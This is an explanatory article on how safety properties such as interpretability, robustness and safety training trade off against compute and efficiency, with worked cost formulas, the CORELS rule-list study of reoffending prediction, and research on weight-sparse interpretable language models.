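# Trade-offs between efficiency and safety properties in AI design

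## Efficiency, safety properties and how their trade-off is measured

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Building and running one takes computing power, data and electricity, and designers try to use these efficiently, getting as much capability as they can from each. They may also want the system to have safety properties, such as reaching answers in a way people can follow, continuing to work when someone tries to fool it, protecting private data and refusing to help with a crime. Some of these properties slow a system down, require more training data or lower its accuracy, while others have almost no such drawbacks. According to one argument about how AI develops, developers who put efficiency first will put off the properties that substantially reduce it, including some that are hard to add later.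 Judging this argument requires measuring how much each property reduces efficiency.

### What training and running a model consume

Most of today's best-known AI systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple processing units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. Text or an image enters the first layer as numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference is running the trained network, with its weights fixed, to answer a query.

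Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of text. Post-training consists of shorter stages that shape the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to imitate good answers or favour the answers that people preferred. Developers usually do safety training during post-training (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*).

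The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a standard formula that *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) applies, generating one token takes about

$$2P + 2LDn$$

operations, where $P$ is the number of weights, $L$ the number of layers, $D$ their width and $n$ the number of tokens already in the text. The $2P$ is one multiplication and one addition for every weight. The rest pays for attention, the mechanism that relates the current token to earlier ones. Take a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. When the text is 128 tokens long, the weights account for 16 billion operations and attention for only 34 million. At 100,000 tokens attention takes about 26 billion and has become the larger item.

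Compute efficiency is the capability a system gets per operation, sample efficiency is the capability it gets per training example, and energy efficiency is the capability it gets per joule of energy. Designers can often improve one by giving up some of another. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted models that could learn human preferences from small datasets, so they added a training stage on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. This stage required more computation, but large models then learned more from the same 500 or 5,000 comparisons.

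Research that counts these costs goes by the name "Green AI", after a position paper from the Allen Institute for AI. There Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, used the term for work that gets new results without more computation, and "Red AI" for work that in effect buys accuracy with massive computing power. A later review with the same main title, *Green AI* (2025), found that researchers still widely cite their definition as the anchor. They estimated the cost of a research result $R$ as

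$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

with $E$ the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training set and $H$ the number of trial runs. $H$ is easy to forget. It probably weighs on safety work in particular, since an unfamiliar design may take many trial runs before it performs well.

### Interpretability, robustness and ethical constraints

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. If a bank uses an interpretable model to turn down a loan application, the clerk can point to the missed payment that decided it. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz distinguish two uses of the word. It can refer to a model whose own mechanism people can follow, or to a rationale produced after the prediction, which may offer reasons without revealing the mechanism.

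Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change or someone chooses them to mislead it. A robust spam filter still catches an advertisement after the sender swaps some letters for digits. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) also counts withstanding random noise and inputs unlike the training data as part of robustness.

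Ethical constraints are limits on what a system may do or disclose. For example, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word should never suggest another customer's card number.

Developers can train a model to have a safety property from the start or retrofit the property to a finished model. The two approaches can produce different properties that share a name, as with the two meanings of interpretability. They also differ in where they reduce efficiency.

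### The Pareto frontier

Suppose three spam filters cost the same to run. Filter A sorts 95% of ordinary mail correctly and catches 60% of disguised spam. Filter B also sorts 95% correctly but catches 80% of the disguised spam. Filter C sorts 97% correctly and catches 50%. Switching from A to B improves robustness without reducing accuracy on ordinary mail. Choosing between B and C involves a trade-off, because B catches more disguised spam and C sorts ordinary mail more accurately.

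B and C lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can improve on one goal only by getting worse on another. A lies inside it. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to resource use, counting a model as Pareto efficient when it uses the fewest resources among models of similar quality, or has the highest quality among models that use similar resources. So one safe system performing worse than one ordinary system does not establish a trade-off, because the safe system may be poorly designed.

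Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a trade-off. The two goals must conflict, so that no available option satisfies both, and the choice must be hard, with neither option clearly better overall. They argue that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fails the second condition. Scientists check its predictions in the laboratory and do not yet understand how proteins fold, so accuracy clearly comes first for now.

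Nobody knows exactly where the frontier lies. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with each other. Engineers can plot only the frontier of designs that people have tried, and a better design may move it. Comparisons between designs also favour established ones. Dehghani and colleagues point out that methods which seem to train faster attract more users, who then optimise them further. A safety-oriented design that has had much less tuning will look less efficient than it could be.

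### Two ways to state the price

One way to measure the trade-off between efficiency and safety is to give a safer design and a less safe one the same resources and report how much less capable the safer design is. The other is to set a fixed level of capability and report how many times more resources the safer design needs to reach it.

The same gap between two models can look small when measured in loss and large when measured in compute, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two language models are trained on the same budget, and the ordinary one reaches a loss of 3.0 while the interpretable one reaches 3.4. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. In the usual units, these losses correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 5% and 3.3% respectively (as geometric averages). If the interpretable model's loss falls by 0.2 each time its training compute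 grows tenfold, closing the gap of 0.4 takes two tenfold increases, or 100 times the compute. If the ordinary model cost \$1 million to train, an interpretable model of equal quality would cost \$100 million.

In general, with a gap of $g$ and an improvement of $s$ per tenfold increase in compute, the cost at equal capability is

$$10^{g/s}.$$

With $s = 0.4$, closing the same gap would take 10 times as much compute, and with $s = 0.1$, 10,000 times as much. The flatter the curve, the more compute it takes to recover a small loss of quality, and Schwartz and colleagues describe flat curves as normal in the field, with a linear gain in performance requiring an exponentially larger model. The formula also assumes that the improvement continues at a steady rate. If the interpretable model's curve levels off above 3.0, no amount of compute closes the gap. The estimated factor is most reliable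 when researchers have trained models on both sides of the target.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an equal-compute comparison between ordinary language models and versions with an added "concept module" just before the output layer. At each of four compute levels, the researchers trained four to six sizes of model, adjusting the amount of text to keep total compute within 15% of the target. The module's share of the weights shrinks sharply as models grow, because its size is proportional to the width of the network, while the rest grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. In the smallest models, the module was bigger than everything else combined. The efficiency loss measured on a small model can therefore be a very poor estimate of the loss in a large one.

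For safety training, researchers often state the price as a safety tax, or alignment tax. Sun and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after it. A model that falls from 70 to 67 has paid three points. This is a difference in capability only, and it leaves out what the safety training itself cost. It also depends on the choice of benchmarks: a test that marks a justified refusal as a failure will report a tax where the model is doing what its developers intended.

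The term began with a broader meaning. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularised the name. An early version measured the tax in added development time. Readers of Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* could vote on the proposition that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a reckless one, or two years longer. In their Alignment Forum entry on the term, markovial and Dakara include developer time, extra compute and lost performance. They write that with no tax there is no reason to deploy the unsafe version, and that with the maximum tax the safe version is useless.

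Most writers expect something in between, though *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes that safety must reduce capability. In the formula above, the tax is negative when a model's benchmark scores improve during safety training. Model size also matters. Askell and colleagues found that a long prompt asking for good behaviour reduced the abilities of small models but left those of large ones roughly unchanged.

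### One-off and recurring costs

A developer pays for training once and for inference with every query. If training costs $T$, and the system answers $N$ queries at a cost of $c$ each, then

$$\text{total} = T(1+a) + Nc(1+b)$$

where $a$ is the fraction that a safety property adds to training and $b$ the fraction it adds to each query. The property's own cost is $Ta + Ncb$.

Suppose training costs \$100 million and each query costs one cent. A property that adds 50% to the training cost and 5% to the cost of each query has a one-off cost of \$50 million and a recurring cost of \$500,000 per billion queries. The recurring cost equals the one-off cost after 100 billion queries, which a service handling a billion queries a day would reach in 100 days. After a trillion queries, the recurring cost is \$500 million, ten times the one-off cost. A small $b$ can therefore matter more than a large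 $a$ for a popular product, while the reverse is true for a research model that few people use.

Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work. Those figures are old, but if anything, $b$ carries more weight now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

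Developers can sometimes replace recurring computation with one-off training. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt, which a model has to process before it can answer anyone. They also trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original model did with it.

Retrofitted safeguards differ widely in $b$. If a separate model with 8 billion weights checks each exchange and generates a four-token verdict, the verdict takes at least 64 billion operations by the formula for generating tokens. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed. A probe layer with 10,000 inputs and 500 outputs needs 10 million operations, thousands of times fewer than the separate model. This comparison does not cover whether the probe catches as much.

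### Why measures of efficiency disagree

So far "cost" has meant operations in some places and dollars in others. These two measures don't necessarily rise and fall together, or with the number of weights (or parameters), running time or electricity use. Dehghani and colleagues illustrate this with four versions of one image classifier that differ mainly in the size of the patches into which they cut the picture.

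| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Of the four versions, the one with the largest patches has the most parameters, but it uses about 1/84 as many operations as the one with the smallest patches and runs 65 times faster.

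Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting operations, because the count does not depend on the machine and directly reflects the work done. Electricity use varies with the hardware, and carbon emissions vary with both the hardware and the local power supply. Dehghani and colleagues object that a count of operations ignores how many of them can run at the same time and how long the chip waits for data from memory. In their tests, a deep, narrow network looked better than a shallow, wide one when they counted operations or parameters, but most of that advantage disappeared when they measured speed, because layers must run one after another. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also warns that these counts often fail to predict efficiency in practice.

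Comparing two designs by giving them the same number of operations can be unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe a comparison in which researchers shrank the standard model to 20 million parameters to equalise compute, while the new design kept 425 million. A safety comparison can be unfair to either design in the same way. Dehghani and colleagues advise reporting all the available measures and limiting any claim to the setup that produced it.

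Operation counts differ most from actual time and electricity use for sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. In principle, a computer can skip the zeros, which often cuts the number of operations by several orders of magnitude. But current chips are much better at running dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, because they process large blocks of numbers efficiently and lose time fetching scattered ones from memory. A safety property that depends on sparsity can therefore require few operations but still take a lot of time and electricity.

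## Short rule lists against black-box scores for predicting reoffending

A sparse network may run slowly on today's chips, but some interpretable models are so small that a person can run them without a computer. Researchers built one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and compared it with a commercial score that US courts use.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and judges consult the score in decisions about bail and parole. The calculation uses more than 130 pieces of information, such as how often the defendant has moved in the past year. The formula is a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant can check how it produced a score.

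Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a transparent model could predict reoffending equally well. Their program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), looks for the best short list of if-then rules and proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. They ran it on records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on people in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict which of 6,907 people would face a new charge within two years. A typical result was:

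1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers ran CORELS ten times, each time training on nine-tenths of the records and testing on the rest. Seven runs gave this list or a close variant, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. On average the lists were right 66.5% of the time. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when a score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of a new charge. The gap is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was almost two percentage points.

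Neither result is impressive, since about 46% of these people faced a new charge and predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. COMPAS is also a poor stand-in for complex models in general. Experts designed it by hand, and Cynthia Rudin noted in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues made a more informative comparison by running eight other learning methods on the same data, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. None differed significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

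Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones, the error pattern for which COMPAS has been most criticised. Because the rules were visible, Angelino and colleagues could suggest a reason for the disparity: Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6.

### How CORELS finds the list

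CORELS gives each list a score, which it tries to make as low as possible:

$$R = \text{error} + \lambda K$$

The error is the fraction of training cases that the list misclassifies, $K$ is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct more than 1% of the training cases to be worth including.

In a made-up set of 1,000 defendants, 460 reoffended. Rule A predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences, which covers 250 people, 170 of whom reoffended. Rule B covers 80 of the remaining people, 48 of whom reoffended, and rule C covers another 40, 23 of whom reoffended. The final "otherwise" rule predicts no reoffending for everyone else.

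| List | Wrong predictions | $R$ with $\lambda = 0.01$ | $R$ with $\lambda = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 460 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| A | 370 | 0.380 | 0.375 |
| A, B | 354 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| A, B, C | 348 | 0.378 | 0.363 |

Rule C corrects the predictions for a net six people, or 0.6% of the cases. That gain is just enough to justify including the rule under the lower penalty per rule, but not under the higher one.

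Trying every list would take too long, so CORELS uses branch and bound. It extends partial lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest $R$ that any extension of each could reach. Suppose the best list so far has $R = 0.374$, with $\lambda = 0.01$, and CORELS reaches a list that starts with a rule that applies to all men. There are 800 men, 395 of whom reoffended, so the rule does best by predicting "no" and gets 395 people wrong. Later rules can't correct those errors, because a list stops at the first rule that fits. Even if the later rules made no errors, $R$ would be at least $0.395 + 0.01 = 0.405$, so CORELS can discard every list that starts with this rule. With the 122 conditions in the Broward experiment, that would eliminate about 204 million five-rule lists at once.

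Several other bounds shrink the search further:

- A rule must cover at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the cases, or its price exceeds anything it could gain.
- When several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, only the best order needs extending.
- If two people have identical records but only one reoffended, any list must get one of them wrong, so CORELS can count that error in advance.

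On the Broward data, the bound on identical records mattered most. Without it, the search had still not finished when the researchers stopped it, after more than two hours on average.

None of this guarantees a fast search on other data. With $M$ conditions, the number of partial lists that CORELS might have to examine is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K_{\max}} \frac{M!}{(M-k)!}$$

where $K_{\max}$ is the smaller of $M$ and $1/(2\lambda)$, rounded down. Each additional rule multiplies the number of lists by almost $M$, so the total grows exponentially with length. For the Broward settings ($M = 122$, $\lambda = 0.005$) the limit is about $10^{182}$.

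On the Broward data, CORELS examined 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Checking every list of up to five rules would have taken nine hours, and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. The program usually found the best list in about a second and spent the remaining time proving that it was the best. Searches took much longer when the best list had more rules. On records of New York police stops, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.04 to 0.0025 lengthened the best list from two rules to between six and ten, and the running time rose from 0.6 seconds to 27 minutes. Better hardware has made these searches faster. Angelino and colleagues estimate that their Broward search would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from 1984.

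People also have to prepare the data. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands, the youngest covering everyone under 25. The researchers replaced these with finer bands for young adults, and CORELS could not have produced the first two rules above without them. Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, writes that experts in each field must decide what counts as interpretable there and construct suitable inputs. She adds that many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models.

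Once the list exists, using it costs almost nothing. In the earlier cost formula, $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

A court could keep COMPAS and add an explanation, which developers often produce by fitting a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions. Rudin argues against relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. If the second model matched the first perfectly, the court could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which.

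A second model fitted to explain a black box may make the same predictions using different factors. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race. An explanation can also be too vague to help. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. In Rudin's example, the map for classifying a photograph as a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for classifying it as a flute.

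She adds that judges need to combine a score with facts outside it. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges who could see the formula would know to consider the seriousness of the charge separately, but with only the score, they may assume it is already included.

These objections matter most when someone has to justify a decision about one person. An imperfect explanation can still help developers find faults. Rudin describes a medical classifier that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. Her argument applies less directly to methods that examine a neural network's internal workings after training, since these don't fit a second model to its outputs.

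Rudin's alternative requires an interpretable model that is accurate enough. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making their sellers report how well interpretable models do. Sellers have little reason to look for such models, because few customers would pay to license a list of three rules. The belief that accuracy requires complexity can also stop people from looking for simpler models. In 2018 the company FICO ran a credit-scoring competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. It performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

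### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's reason for expecting such results elsewhere is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model, the set contains every $f$ with

$$L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon$$

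for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves versions of this idea under stated assumptions, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric version. The geometric argument represents each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within distance $\delta$. If four balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a simple model, so the set has at least four simple models that are also accurate.

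The argument then depends on the assumption that there is always a simple model about as accurate as the complex one. This is plausible if risk rises steadily with the number of past offences, but less so if the outcome depends on particular combinations of many inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data of that kind.

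According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the world produces large Rashomon sets. When data are noisy, analysts have to use simpler models to avoid fitting accidents, and more of the available models look about equally good. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms as a practical check, to see whether they perform alike. On the Broward data, they clearly do. But this makes the rule list's success less remarkable, since it matches the complex models partly because nobody can predict reoffending well from these records.

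### Comparisons across many datasets

Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, working with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, tested how often simple models perform as well as black boxes. They used 90 public datasets in table form, each with two possible outcomes. The interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and linear models with at most seven elements. The black boxes were random forests, small neural networks, support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between classes) and very large versions of the interpretable models. For each dataset, they compared the best interpretable model with the best black box.

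Popular accounts of the study are more favourable to simple models than its published results. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, the researchers claim that for almost 70% of the datasets, an interpretable model could be used without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) also gives a figure of 70%. In the published results, however, the best black box beat the best interpretable model on 68.89% of the datasets, and the interpretable model did at least as well on only 31%. These figures use the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The popular articles may count small losses as no loss, or may have reversed the result.

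The size of the gap is more useful than the number of wins. The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box led by a very large margin on a few, and the interpretable model was far ahead on a few others. Black boxes gained most where no straight boundary could separate the two outcomes. They gained less on noisy data, which fits the many-good-models argument. On datasets where a black box led, training a small interpretable model on the black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes recovered some of the difference on average, and the small model could then replace the black box.

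All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a seven-rule list about pixels would not be useful. Rudin limits her main claim to data with meaningful features, and INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for some image tasks and for generative AI. Grote and Buchholz observe that the debate has mostly concerned social predictions such as reoffending and creditworthiness. Rudin also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a blue jay. They are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks but harder to train. These image results do not show whether a similar approach would work for language models.

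### Newer competitors for tabular data

The 90-dataset study left out gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They have long been among the strongest methods for data in tables, and recent interpretable models perform nearly as well. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and did slightly worse on four.

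Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on many different tables, which can then make predictions about a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap on 49 datasets, where the foundation model TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost scored 0.828. If interpretable models only equal boosted trees, they now probably trail the best black boxes by a few points on average. This inference combines separate experiments, and the gap disappears on some data.

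*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found no meaningful gap between an interpretable model and two less interpretable ones on health-survey data. The interpretable model, a modern additive model called an explainable boosting machine, scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, while the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, whereas TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor, so a screening programme that repeats this regularly would need far less computing time with the interpretable model.

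Another approach is to make foundation models easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes from the training data. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing foundation models. In a reoffending case, a judge could see which past defendants determined the score and how much each one counted. The judge could not see why the network treated those people as similar to the defendant, because the layers that determine similarity remain opaque.

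## Language models trained to be interpretable

A language model's input is text, without columns labelled "age" or "prior offences". During training the model develops its own internal signals for properties of the text, such as whether a quotation is still open, and it need not keep each signal in a separate place. To make these signals easier to find, a team at OpenAI trained models with almost all the connections between neurons removed. People could trace parts of the resulting models step by step, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

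### Superposition

A single neuron in an ordinary language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so labelling the neurons explains little. One possible cause is superposition, in which a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network by packing its signals into fewer neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) starts from this hypothesis.

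Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to track French text, computer code and dates. It can represent French as the pair of activations (1, 0), code as (−0.5, 0.87) and dates as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A later neuron that checks for French reads 1 when French is present and −0.5 when code or a date is. If it ignores negative readings, it gets the right answer. The reading is unreliable only when two of the three occur together, which is rare. The layer uses two neurons instead of three, but its first neuron now responds to all three subjects.

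Superposition therefore makes a network more efficient but harder to read. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured superposition in a small model. They built a network with easily labelled neurons and trained a much narrower dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed together about 150 of the original neurons.

### Setting most weights to zero

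Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. The design closely follows GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but training has an extra step. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix containing the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −0.6, 0.02 and 0.1 would keep only 0.8 and −0.6. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

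OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, rather than the thousands in a dense network. The limit on nonzero weights tightens gradually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at most points in the network. A model this sparse has too few connections to spread one signal over many neurons.

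### Counting the connections behind a behaviour

The team wrote 20 small Python tasks to measure interpretability, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the model that can perform the task, called a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The program learns an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for wrong answers and another for each node left on. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation on the training data. The target is a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.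 The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, and a lower score means a more interpretable model.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model made the model much worse at that circuit's task.

A small circuit may still be incomprehensible, so the team chose three that looked simple and spent about a day working out each by hand.

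### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark among the earlier tokens.
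3. Attention copies the other neuron's signal from there to the current position. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single one more likely.

The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges to the whole network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. The researchers think this is few enough that someone could find the mechanism by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

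Another task is to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Longer text dilutes this average, so two opening brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers could also make the model close an ordinary list with too many brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

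The explanation predicted errors on new inputs, and the complete model made them, which is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count. The explanation also exposed a weakness in models whose internals nobody had examined. However, the bracket circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

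### Whether the pruned circuit is what the model uses

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two language tasks, but only some did on a third task. Drori also found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit the full model doesn't use.

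In one test, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsensical rule. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. There was no reason for the model to learn this rule, yet about 30 nodes were enough to give the correct word more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the rule, with "she" and "he" as the correct words, took about 10 nodes.

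Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs nevertheless found circuits that relied on it. These circuits almost always failed on same-gender sentences, so using them to predict the full model's behaviour on those sentences would usually give the wrong answer.

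Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Unlike OpenAI, Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero instead of their average activation, which may have made the problem worse. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness. The 16-fold figure is provisional until someone repeats the comparison between sparse and dense models with a better pruning method, as Drori proposes.

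### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning. They set a single weight to zero, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For instance, zeroing one weight in OpenAI's sparse model changes its predictions at the words "import" and "from".

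A rule passes the test only if restoring the deleted weight just where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage from deleting it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text. The tests used four models, including a sparse and a dense one from Drori and a small conventional model called Pythia-70m.

| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new texts |
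|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights and vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules. The order of the four models stayed the same whichever one wrote them. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to read, with evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of pruning. However, most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules, several of them for numbers with one, two or three digits.

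### Why scattered weights are slow

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute for both training and inference than dense models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model cost \$1 million to train and one cent per query, a sparse equivalent would cost \$100 million to \$1 billion to train and \$1 to \$10 per query. In the earlier formula, $a$ and $b$ would both be between 99 and 999. Having more users would spread out the training cost but would not reduce the extra cost of each query.

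Part of the reason is that current chips are better suited to dense models. The fastest circuits on a graphics processor, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 of the 32,768 weights in a block of that size affect the result, and nearly all of the chip's work is moving and multiplying zeros.

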